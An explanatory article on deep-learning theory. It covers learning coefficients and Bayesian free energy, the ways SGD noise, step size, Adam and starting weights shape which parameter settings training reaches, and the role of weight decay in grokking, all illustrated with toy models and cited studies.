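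The cross has the largest area, but λ doesn't explain most of its advantage over the strip. The general formula for losses of this kind in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives λ = ½ at every point on the two lines, including the crossing. The crossing has m = 2 and the other points have m = 1, so the crossing gains only a logarithmic factor. For example, we can compare a square with sides of 0.2 around the crossing with a square of the same size around (0.5, 0), a point on one of the lines. The low-loss area in the square at the crossing is 16 times larger at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 28 times larger at ε = 10⁻⁸. The same change in ε increases the strip's advantage over the disc tenfold.

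The learning coefficient matters to Bayesian statistics because it affects how much posterior probability a region receives. Suppose L is the average loss per training example at the best setting in a region, measured as a negative log-likelihood, and n is the number of examples. The region's free energy is the negative logarithm of its posterior weight, before scaling the weights of all regions to add up to 1. For large n it is approximately

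F ≈ nL + λ log n.

A lower free energy means higher posterior probability. The formula follows from the volume law because only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best keep much weight in the posterior. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. The multiplicity adds only the smaller term −(m − 1)·log log n.

If two regions have the same L but learning coefficients of ½ and 1, the ratio of their posterior weights grows roughly as √n. For 10,000 examples, the ratio is about 100, close to the ratio of the strip's area to the disc's at ε = 1/n.

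A region with a smaller λ can also have a lower free energy than a more accurate region, until the number of examples grows large enough. Suppose its loss is higher by 0.001 per example but its λ is lower by ½. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss adds 1 to its free energy and the smaller λ subtracts about 3.5, so the less accurate region has the lower free energy. With 10,000 examples, the extra loss adds 10 and the smaller λ subtracts only 4.6, so the more accurate region has the lower free energy. The switch happens at around 4,200 examples.

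### Estimating the learning coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights, but random sampling near a solution gives the same information. If we draw b with probability proportional to exp(−βb²), where a large β keeps the loss small, the average of βb² is ½ for any β. For the loss a² + b², the average of β(a² + b²) is 1. In both cases, β times the average excess loss is λ.

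The estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies this idea to trained networks. If w* is the list of trained weights, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)),

where Lₙ is the loss on the n training examples and β is set to 1/log n. To draw the nearby settings w, the method starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the loss, plus some random noise. A further term pulls the weights back towards w*, so that the sample describes this solution and not a distant one. This sampling method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.

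*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) applies the estimator to several small models. It reports a λ of 32 for TinyStories-1M, a language model with nominally a million parameters, 39 for a model in the same family with 33 times as many parameters, and 72 for the image classifier ResNet18. If the loss of TinyStories-1M were curved in every direction, its λ would be half its number of parameters, or about 500,000. These networks appear to have far fewer effective constraints than weights. The exact values are less certain, because they depend on how far the sampler moves and how well it explores.

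### Can the learning coefficient distinguish programs?

Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same L, but their learning coefficients can differ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) argues that these differences reflect how a program works internally, so Bayesian learning can favour one algorithm over another even if both give the same answers.

Murfet and Troiani study Turing machines because their programs are explicit tables. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading, the table specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. These programs are discrete, so there is no volume to measure until the space is made continuous. Murfet and Troiani do this by giving each entry in the table a probability of being misread. An ordinary program is then the point where all these probabilities are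 zero, and the loss around it depends on which errors change the program's output.

Murfet and Troiani's most detailed example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It can read three symbols, including a blank, and has two states, "accept" and "reject", so its table has six rows. In each row, a misreading can replace the symbol with either of two others, the state with the other state, or the move with either of two others. That makes five kinds of error per row and 30 in total, each corresponding to a direction in parameter space. They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings with one or two letters.

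For 24 of the 30 directions, no single error changed the output. For example, once the machine has found an A, it doesn't matter what it writes. The other six directions produced only four independent effects. Three of these six directions affect only the string BA, where each can stop the machine from noticing the A in second place. Changes in two of these three directions can be combined so that they cancel out. So the loss is curved in just four of the 30 directions.

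The same approach picks up other kinds of structure. If a program uses separate parts of its table for two sets of inputs, an error in one part can't affect the other set, and the matrix of second derivatives has zeros where the two parts meet. Programs that can correct their own errors have flatter losses. If errors can occur in only d directions and the machine can correct any C of them, then

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

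For the 24 directions in which the example corrects one error, this gives λ ≤ 6, compared with 12 for a program that corrects none. The bound assumes that no errors occur in the other six directions, so it doesn't show that adding error correction to a program lowers its learning coefficient overall.

The work establishes a mathematical link between a program's structure and its loss, but the geometry can change with the choice of universal machine that runs the programs, the model of reading errors and the number of steps. The flatness in the example also holds only to second order, because some pairs of individually harmless errors change the output. Murfet and Troiani describe a second machine for the same task, but they compare its curvature with the first machine's in only one direction, where the two are equal.

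Different algorithms can have the same learning coefficient. In the |x| architecture, with 3 and −3 as the training inputs, zero loss imposes two independent conditions on the weights, one for each output. This is true at both network A and network B, so λ is 1 at both. Their volumes may differ by a constant factor, but Bayesian learning wouldn't increasingly favour one over the other as the amount of data grew.

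### Does any of this apply to SGD?

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood way to train models with degenerate directions. But most networks learn by SGD, which doesn't appear in the free energy formula.

Joar Skalse, who worked on the Mingard study, raised a more basic objection in a 2023 forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise, since a preference for some functions helps only if those functions suit the data. In the model y = abx, if the true slope is 0, the loss is proportional to a²b² and the zero-loss settings form two crossing lines. If the true slope is ½, they form smooth curves, and about an eighth as much area lies within the same loss tolerance. The model therefore favours a slope of 0. But the model y = (1 + ab)x favours a slope of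 1 in the same way. The theory describes both preferences correctly, but whether either preference leads to good predictions depends on how the model is written.

This objection is about generalisation. Whether SGD also favours degenerate solutions is a separate question, which depends largely on the noise in its steps. Larsson analyses the simplest case, in which the noise is equally strong in every direction and never fades. For the loss a²b², suppose training has reached the line b = 0. Noise keeps pushing the weights slightly off the line, and the slope of the loss pushes them back. While they are off the line, the loss also slopes in the a direction. On average, this pulls a towards the crossing point, a = b = 0, with strength 1/a, so the pull grows as the weights get closer. In the limit of small learning rates, Larsson's calculation suggests that the weights reach the crossing point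 and stay there.

With the loss a⁴b², the line a = 0 has λ = ¼ and the rest of the line b = 0 has λ = ½. Weights that start on b = 0 should drift along it until they reach a = 0, then stay on that line and keep moving along it. Larsson derives similar behaviour for a broad class of losses, in which training moves to increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set. He doesn't prove that the training process converges to this limiting behaviour, and his derivation requires a smoothness that relu networks lack.

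Real SGD noise is different because it comes from differences between batches. If a network fits every training example exactly, every batch has a gradient of zero and SGD stops wherever it is on the zero-loss set. Even when random errors in the labels keep the gradients noisy, the noise can vanish in the directions that would move the weights off the set of solutions. In the model y = abx with a true slope of 0, a noisy label at b = 0 still changes b unless a is also zero, and training can drift towards the crossing point much as Larsson describes. In the model y = ab²x, the gradients for both a and b are zero whenever b = 0, so no batch can move the weights off that line.

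The forum post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations of small models like these. When a line of solutions had one curved direction, SGD zigzagged along the line to the most degenerate point, which agrees qualitatively with the Bayesian posterior. When every direction on the line was flat to second order, the runs stopped near the line and stayed spread out along it, although no barrier separated them from the more degenerate point. In models with one weight, SGD escaped from a sharply curved minimum to a degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough, but it didn't escape from a degenerate minimum to a more degenerate one during the simulations. The post explains the sticking by proving that, in its models, the strength of the noise in each direction near a solution is proportional to the curvature in that direction.

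These models have only one or two weights, and a large network's loss will usually be curved in at least some directions. But the models still show that SGD doesn't always end where the Bayesian posterior is concentrated. Degeneracy can attract SGD to a solution from a distance and then hold it there, even when a more degenerate one is available.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to adjust the Bayesian prediction to account for this slowing. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages delay a moving particle. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time, t^(1/2). In their model it grows as t^(d_s/(2λ)), where d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly training spreads through the parameter settings it can reach. For TinyStories-1M, λ = 32 and d_s = 21.4, so the exponent is about 0.33. For ResNet18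 it is 0.004, so training a million times as long would increase the distance by only about 6%.

They then derive a steady state, a distribution over weights that further training would leave unchanged:

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

Here γ sets the strength of the pull towards lower loss, D measures how freely the weights move, and ξ is the distance over which the model averages the fine detail of the landscape. This has the form of a "tempered" Bayesian posterior, which raises the likelihood of the data to some power. A smaller D concentrates the distribution more tightly on the settings with the lowest loss.

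To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than SGLD, which they used to approximate the Bayesian posterior. After they corrected the SGD frequencies with their formula, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. However, they had chosen ξ = 0.5 by checking which values made their theory fit the SGD results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The choice also affects what the theory means, because D is smaller where λ is smaller if ξ is below 1, but larger there if ξ is above 1.

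Hennick and De Baerdemacker's 2026 ICLR abstract limits the result to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists". Their derivation also assumes large batches and doesn't cover Adam. The most important restriction for comparing algorithms is that D, and therefore the learning coefficient λ, must be roughly constant across the region. The formula can therefore describe how SGD spreads among similar solutions, but it doesn't give the odds of ending in one of two separate regions with different learning coefficients.

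## Why do equal functions with different weights train differently?

Volumes and learning coefficients describe whole regions of parameter space, but each step of SGD depends on the weights at a single point. A network with two weights is enough to show what difference this makes. It computes

f(x) = a·b·x,

where b is the weight into its one hidden unit and a is the weight out of it. There is one training example, x = 1 with a desired output of 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes f(x) = x by the same algorithm, which multiplies the input by b and then by a. The pairs (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) are therefore parametric variants, and rescaling turns any one of them into the others.

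Let s = ab − 1 be the residual, the amount by which the output is too high. The slope of the loss is s·b for the weight a and s·a for the weight b, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes the changes

a → a − ηsb and b → b − ηsa.

Each weight moves in proportion to the size of the other one. The rest of the model's behaviour follows from these two updates.

### How far one step moves the function

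Multiplying the two new weights together gives the new product:

ab → ab − ηs(a² + b²) + η²s²ab.

When η is small, the last term hardly matters, so the function changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². Suppose three networks have all learned f(x) = x, and the desired output then changes from 1 to 2. The table gives the result of one step with η = 0.01.

| Weights (a, b) | a² + b² | Output at x = 1 after one step |
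|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.020 |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | 1.043 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 2.000 |

The first network has covered 2% of the distance to the new target, and the last has covered all of it. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the same problem for ReLU networks in general. Gradient descent isn't "rescaling invariant", which means that two networks that are rescaled copies of each other generally won't be after a step of training. In one of the paper's examples, two equivalent networks compute very different functions after a single update.

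The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Here the kernel is (a² + b²)·x·x′ for inputs x and x′, so rescaling changes only the speed of learning. In a network with many units, rescaling some of them can also alter which outputs change together.

### What small steps conserve

As the learning rate approaches zero, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, a smooth motion down the slope of the loss. Under gradient flow, a² and b² both change at the rate −2sab, so a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

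For example, a network that starts at (0.5, 0.5) and one that starts at (5, 0.05) both compute 0.25x. Gradient flow takes the first to (1, 1) and the second to about (5.004, 0.200). The two functions are equal at the start and at the end, but the second network's weights remain very unequal. The second network also learns about 50 times faster at first, because its a² + b² is about 25 and the first network's is 0.5.

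The conserved difference supplies exactly the information about speed that the function leaves out, because

a² + b² = √((a² − b²)² + 4(ab)²).

The current product ab and the difference a² − b² together determine the whole course of training under gradient flow, but the product alone does not.

Larger networks have many conserved quantities of this kind. In a relu network, gradient flow conserves the sum of each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias. In an attention head, where the scores depend only on the product QKᵀ, it conserves the matrix QᵀQ − KᵀK. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) relates such laws to Noether's theorem, which links conserved quantities in physics, such as energy, to symmetries.

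### Flat and sharp copies of one function

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest curvature of the loss there, which equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). For the two-weight model at any point with ab = 1, the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which rescaling moves the weights, because rescaling doesn't change the loss. The sharpness is therefore a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

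The sharpness has no upper limit, since a can be as large as we like if b is small enough. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved the same for relu networks with one hidden layer. Starting from any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, rescaling the layers can make the sharpness exceed any chosen number without changing the function.

Dinh and colleagues challenged the popular idea that networks generalise well because SGD finds flat minima. Two networks that compute the same function make identical predictions on new data even if their minima differ in sharpness, so sharpness alone can't explain how good those predictions are. They also showed that measuring flatness by volume doesn't help, because the connected low-loss region around any such minimum has infinite volume if the weights are unbounded. This is one reason why comparisons of volume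 need a prior or a bounded region.

Sharpness may still matter to training despite this argument. SGD may tend to reach flat copies of a function rather than sharp ones, and this tendency may also affect which function it finds.

A minimum can't be arbitrarily flat. With ab = 1, the lowest possible sharpness, a² + b², is 2. If the network multiplies its input by L weights in a row instead of two, the lowest possible sharpness at zero loss is L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) finds that this lower limit grows similarly with depth in linear networks whose weights are matrices, and shows that the sharpness can become arbitrarily high if one of the matrices is small enough.

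### Which minima can a given step size hold?

Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the sharpest direction by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the sharpness. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/λ.

The two-weight model is therefore stable at (1, 1) for step sizes below 1, but at (10, 0.1) only for step sizes below about 0.02. With η = 0.03, a small error at (1, 1) shrinks by 6% per step. At (10, 0.1), each step multiplies a small error by about −2, so an output that is too high by 0.001 is next too low by 0.002, then too high by 0.004.

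This growth needn't continue for ever. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, studied the same loss, with a and b as either numbers or vectors. For a target of 1, they proved that gradient descent converges from almost every starting point (a₀, b₀) if η is no larger than 1/3 and no larger than

4/(a₀² + b₀² + 4).

This allows step sizes up to nearly twice the usual limit when the starting point is very unbalanced. Gradient descent then reaches a minimum where a² + b² ≤ 2/η. If it starts near (10, 0.1) with η = 0.03, a² + b² is at most 66.7 at that minimum, so it ends no further out than about (8.16, 0.12).

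The final weights can be much more balanced than the bound requires. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues used two vectors of ten numbers each, with initial lengths of 18 and 0.09. With a learning rate of about 0.012, the distance between the vectors fell from 18.0 to 0.015. A small enough learning rate would have preserved most of the original imbalance. In this model, the learning rate can determine which parametric variant training reaches, even without randomness.

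### The edge of stability in larger networks

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the limit 2/η also matters in networks too complicated to solve by hand. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. Once it reached the limit, it stayed at or just above it, and the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over longer ones.

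One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With a step size of η = 0.01, its sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training recovered. In another run, the researchers reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled at 200. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

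The two-weight model explains where the limit on sharpness comes from, but not why sharpness keeps rising until it reaches that limit. With small steps, the model's sharpness stops changing once ab = 1, whereas the sharpness of an image classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They didn't know why sharpness rises, or whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way. Rescaling can't explain the rise in their tanh network, because tanh units don't have rescaling symmetry.

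Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that two-layer networks and similar simple models often finish training with a sharpness well below the limit of 2/η. They construct a different simple function for which they prove that training ends with a sharpness just under that limit.

With SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a particular value. Larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower, according to earlier work that Cohen and colleagues cite. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, raises the limit. With standard momentum, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction of the previous step carried over, so β = 0.9 gives 3.8/η.

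### Noise pushes the weights towards balance

Gradient flow conserves a² − b², but steps of finite size don't. Squaring the two updates and subtracting gives

a² − b² → (1 − η²s²)(a² − b²).

The terms proportional to ηs cancel, which leaves a factor that depends only on the square of the residual. If ηs is nonzero and between −1 and 1, every step brings the two squares closer together, whether the output was too high or too low.

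If the network fits its single example exactly, s is zero and this effect stops. Label noise keeps it going. Suppose the network starts at (2, ½) with η = 0.1, and each step uses a label of 0 or 2, with equal probability, instead of 1. The average label is still 1, but the residual at the start is either 1 or −1.

If it is 1, the first step gives weights (1.95, 0.3) and an output of 0.585, and if it is −1, weights (2.05, 0.7) and an output of 1.435. In both cases, a² − b² falls by 1%, from 3.75 to 3.7125. The table lists the zero-loss weights for each value of a² − b², assuming the same 1% decrease at every step.

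| Steps | a² − b² | Weights with ab = 1 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| 100 | 1.37 | (1.38, 0.73) | 2.43 |
| 200 | 0.50 | (1.13, 0.88) | 2.06 |
| 500 | 0.02 | (1.01, 0.99) | 2.00 |

The real decrease is slightly faster on average, because the network's own errors add to the noise in the residual. Halving the learning rate makes the drift take about four times as many steps, and averaging over batches of ten independent labels makes it take about ten times as many.

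Ziyin and colleagues derive a continuous version of this result, which they call the law of balance. It applies to any loss with a rescaling symmetry between two sets of weights, including those of a relu unit. In larger networks, SGD balances the strength of the gradient noise in the two sets, and the sizes of the weights need only become roughly equal. The researchers trained a relu network with 200 hidden units to reproduce its 20 inputs from noisy labels. The gradient noise in its two layers moved towards exact balance, while the sizes of the layers' weights balanced only approximately.

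The type of noise matters. Ziyin and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the two-weight model with independent random noise added to each weight. This noise raises a² and b² equally on average, so nothing pulls their difference towards zero, and the difference wandered further and further. SGD behaves differently because a noisy residual changes both weights at once, each by an amount proportional to the other.

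*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) covers a broader class of continuous symmetries. It proves that SGD noise favours one point among the weight settings that a symmetry connects, and infers that SGD's solutions don't depend on the initial weights, whereas gradient descent's depend on them strongly. The theorem concerns only where the weights lie along a symmetry direction, so it doesn't imply that training from every random seed leads to the same function.

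Label noise can change the function too. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), by Damian, Ma and Lee, describes experiments that started from image classifiers with 100% training accuracy but poor accuracy on new images. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there, because it stops once a network fits every example exactly. When the researchers randomly changed labels with a probability of 0.2, training moved to flatter solutions that generalised much better. From one of the two starting points, accuracy on new images matched that of a network trained normally with SGD, and from the other it came within 1%.

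This is consistent with the argument of Dinh and colleagues. Moving along the rescaling direction makes the weights flatter without changing any of the network's predictions. But a large network with zero training loss can usually also move in other directions, some of which change its predictions on new data. A drift towards flatness can therefore affect which function the network learns as well as which weights it ends up with.

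### When the starting weights change the final function

With one input and one training example, every setting of the two-weight model's weights that reaches zero loss computes the same function. If a network has two inputs but only one example, many functions fit that example, and the starting weights can determine which one the network learns.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analysed a network of this kind. It has one hidden unit without a relu and computes f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Suppose three copies start with the function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and gradient flow trains them on one example, x = (1, 0), with a target output of 1.

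| Starting a | Starting (w₁, w₂) | Final function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.05, 0.05) | x₁ + 0.50x₂ |
| 0.84 | (0.59, 0.59) | x₁ + 0.65x₂ |
| 0.05 | (10, 10) | x₁ + x₂ |

The training example doesn't use x₂, so w₂ doesn't change. In the first network, a is large, so the incoming weight w₁ changes much faster than a, and the network's response to x₂ stays nearly the same. In the last network, the outgoing weight a changes faster instead, and doubling a doubles the response to both inputs. In the middle network, where a² = w₁² + w₂², both layers change.

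On the new input (0, 1), the three networks return 0.50, 0.65 and 1. Before training, they gave the same output for every input and were rescaled copies of each other, so they also used the same algorithm. They were then trained on the same data and fitted it perfectly. Their final behaviour differs only because their starting weights differed, which no test of the original function could have detected.

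Kunin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for this type of network. The final function is a compromise between small coefficients and keeping the direction of the initial function, and the conserved difference a² − (w₁² + w₂²) determines how much each counts. They call networks with a positive difference "upstream", because the earlier layer learns faster, and those with a negative difference "downstream".

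The overall size of the starting weights can matter as much as their balance. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied the model

f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)·xᵢ,

with every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at the same value α. The two squares cancel, so the network returns zero for every input at first, whatever α is.

Suppose there are two inputs and one training example, x = (1, 2), with a desired output of 2. Any coefficients β₁ and β₂ with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit this example. A formula from the paper gives the coefficients that gradient flow reaches.

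| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

Large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, β₁² + β₂², while small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, |β₁| + |β₂|, which relies almost entirely on one input. This again happens because each weight's slope depends on the current weights. When α is large, the weights have to change by only a small fraction, so the coefficients' learning speeds stay almost constant. When α is small, the weights have to grow many times over, and their growth compounds. The weight on the second input grows faster from the start because x₂ is larger, so it is large enough to nearly fit the example before the other weight has grown much.

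Large starting weights therefore produce lazy learning, or the kernel regime, and small ones produce the rich regime. The rich regime needs fewer examples when only a few inputs matter. Woodworth and colleagues show that if r of the d inputs matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to r·log d in the rich regime and to d in the kernel regime. But very small weights also make training slow, because the gradients start close to zero.

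These results describe where gradient flow ends on a squared-error loss. For classification with deep linear networks, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that even very large starting weights lead to the rich solution if training continues indefinitely. Real training runs stop much earlier, so the initial scale can still affect what the network learns.

In relu networks, the balance between layers also affects how quickly the set of inputs that switch each unit on can change, because small incoming weights can change direction quickly. Kunin and colleagues found that upstream starting weights could therefore speed up the learning of new features in relu networks, but not in linear ones.

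To test this in practice, the researchers made the first layer's starting weights smaller. In networks without normalisation layers, which rescale activations automatically, they also enlarged the last layer's weights to keep the initial function the same. Upstream networks needed fewer examples to learn an artificial task with a hierarchical structure. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the researchers shrank only the initial embeddings, which held less than 6% of the parameters. This greatly shortened the delay before grokking.

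The theory behind these experiments covers shallow networks and gradient flow. Kunin and colleagues note that the finite steps and noise of SGD break the conservation laws the theory relies on. If training runs long enough for this noise to balance the layers, the initial imbalance will disappear from the weights, although the features the network learned early may remain.

### Does noise matter when no example is repeated?

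Many studies of SGD noise train a network on the same examples repeatedly, but large language models train on most of their text only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations using two kinds of image classifier and GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model. To vary the noise, they changed the batch size, since smaller batches make noisier steps, and they compared runs after the same number of steps.

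When training repeated examples, the noisier runs often ended with a lower loss on new data. With fresh data, this advantage disappeared and runs with larger batches consistently did better. The ImageNet experiments only approximated fresh data, by limiting training to ten passes and randomly altering the images.

The "golden path" hypothesis proposes that SGD on fresh data follows the route gradient descent would take without noise, and that noise makes the network stray from this route and perform somewhat worse but doesn't set it on a different one. To test this, researchers started some runs with small batches and switched to large ones partway through. After the switch, the loss fell sharply and then followed almost the same curve as in runs that used large batches throughout, apart from a shift in time.

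Vyas and colleagues also measured the average distance between two networks' output probabilities on test data, at equal loss. After the switch, the distance between a formerly noisy network and a low-noise one was almost the same as the distance between two low-noise networks with different random seeds, so the earlier noise had no detectable effect of its own on those outputs.

This is strong evidence against the idea that SGD noise explains why models trained on fresh data perform well, but weaker evidence about the weights. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the runs follow one path in parameter space, and they say a simple version of that claim is false because of reordered units, inactive units and other differences. In the two-weight model, noise moves the weights from (2, ½) to (1, 1) even if every noisy label is new, but comparing outputs at the end of training would show no difference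 between the two settings.

The comparison also uses differences between seeds as its baseline, and those can be large. The BERT models of McCoy and colleagues agreed closely on familiar data but not on sentences that exposed a shortcut. Vyas and colleagues compared outputs on ordinary test data, so two networks on the same golden path could still differ in that way. Their results concern only the noise from small batches, so they don't rule out effects of the initial scale or balance of the weights.

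### What changes under Adam?

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight with consistently small slopes can therefore move as far as one with large slopes. On the first step, every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its slope.

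In the two-weight model, Adam reduces the difference in training speed between parametric variants. If the target changes from 1 to 2 and η is 0.01, Adam's first step takes (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01) and (10, 0.1) to (10.01, 0.11). The outputs become 1.020 and 1.101, compared with 1.020 and 2.000 under plain gradient descent. With Adam, the function changes at a rate proportional to a + b (for positive weights) instead of a² + b², so the lopsided network learns about 5 times as fast as the balanced one instead of 50 times.

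Adam also changes the conserved quantity. When the steps are small and the weights change slowly compared with Adam's averages, both weights move by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so a − b stays roughly constant instead of a² − b². Noisy labels don't alter this, because a noisy residual also moves both weights up or down together. Starting from (2, ½), plain SGD with noisy labels drifts towards (1, 1), but Adam has no comparable drift at this level of approximation.

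The limit on the step size also takes a different form. If σ is the typical size of recent residuals and we ignore momentum, Adam is stable near a minimum when

η < 2σ/(a + b).

For the same σ, the step-size limit at (1, 1) is about 5 times the limit at (10, 0.1), compared with 50 times for gradient descent. But the limit now falls as the residuals shrink, so a fixed step size that is stable early in training can become too large later.

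These calculations leave out much of what happens in a real network, where slopes differ between examples and Adam's averages lag behind the weights. But they show that the law of balance and the limit 2/η don't carry over unchanged from SGD to Adam. A model trained with Adam could keep an imbalance that SGD would have removed, unless something else, such as weight decay, reduces it. Weight decay shrinks large weights by more than small ones.

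## Can parameter values decide which algorithm training ends with?

Weight decay can change a network's algorithm as well as its weights. It adds a penalty to the loss, usually a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights, and this penalty may be larger for one algorithm than for another that computes the same function.

In the |x| network, a hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a adds w² + a² to this sum. Rescaling the unit leaves the product wa unchanged, and the sum is smallest when w and a are the same size, where it equals 2|wa|. To compare two algorithms fairly, we should use the parametric variant of each that has the smallest sum.

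| Network | Squared weights as given | After the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| A′ | 6.25 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 |

Weight decay moves A′ towards A, which changes the weights but not the algorithm. It can also change the algorithm, by moving B towards A. On the path of networks that all compute |x| exactly, with A at t = 0 and B at t = 1, the lowest weight-decay penalty at each t is 4 + t², so it falls steadily from 5 at B to 4 at A.

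Whether gradient descent takes this path depends on the weights of B's idle unit. If they are (−1, 0) and the weight decay is weak, the penalty shrinks the weight c on the direct path, which makes outputs for negative inputs slightly too small. The slope of the loss then makes the idle unit's outgoing weight grow. The unit gradually takes over the negative inputs, and the network ends very close to A. If the idle unit's weights are (0, 0), the slopes for both are zero, so the unit stays idle and the network keeps B's algorithm. These two versions of B start with the same function and algorithm, but the same training leaves them with different algorithms.

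The result also depends on which weights the penalty covers. If c were exempt from weight decay, the penalty would be 4 for every network on the path, so weight decay would not favour any of them.

### Why networks memorise first and generalise later

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) make a similar comparison in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network can get every training question right either by memorising the answers or by using a general method, such as adding angles. Its loss can still fall after that, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps decreasing as the score of the right answer pulls further ahead of the others. This favours larger weights, while weight decay favours smaller ones.

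Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Once a network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Grokking then requires the general circuit to be more efficient but slower to form.

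They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was right on every question and a memorised one that was right only on the training questions. The strength of each table was a product of two weights, as in the model f(x) = abx, so a small starting value for one weight slowed the growth of the other. The general table needed half as much norm as the memorised one, but one of its weights started at 0.005 instead of 1. The memorised table dominated at first, until the general one grew significantly after about 2,500 steps and replaced it. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. When the general table needed twice as much norm as the memorised one, it never grew.

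Nanda and colleagues had already found a similar sequence in the transformer they trained on addition modulo 113, which ended up using five frequencies. They removed these frequencies from the network's scores at each stage and measured how much worse it did on its training questions, in order to detect the general method before it affected accuracy on new questions.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | What happened |
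|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss fell, but the network didn't yet use its final frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The network relied more and more on these frequencies, while its loss on new questions stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised solution faded and the loss on new questions suddenly dropped |

The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never grokked.

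### Predictions about the amount of data

Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but a general method already covers them. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. With much less data, training should end with the memorising circuit.

Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, because no general method can fit such labels. In these networks, the parameter norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples, as predicted. It didn't rise in networks that relied almost entirely on the general method.

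The theory also predicted that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions modulo 113, then continued training on only a subset of them. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions fell from 100% to almost zero, even though the general method still answered every question in the subset. They call this "ungrokking". As the theory predicted, the subset size at which it happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on other tasks, and in most of them the threshold didn't depend on weight decay either.

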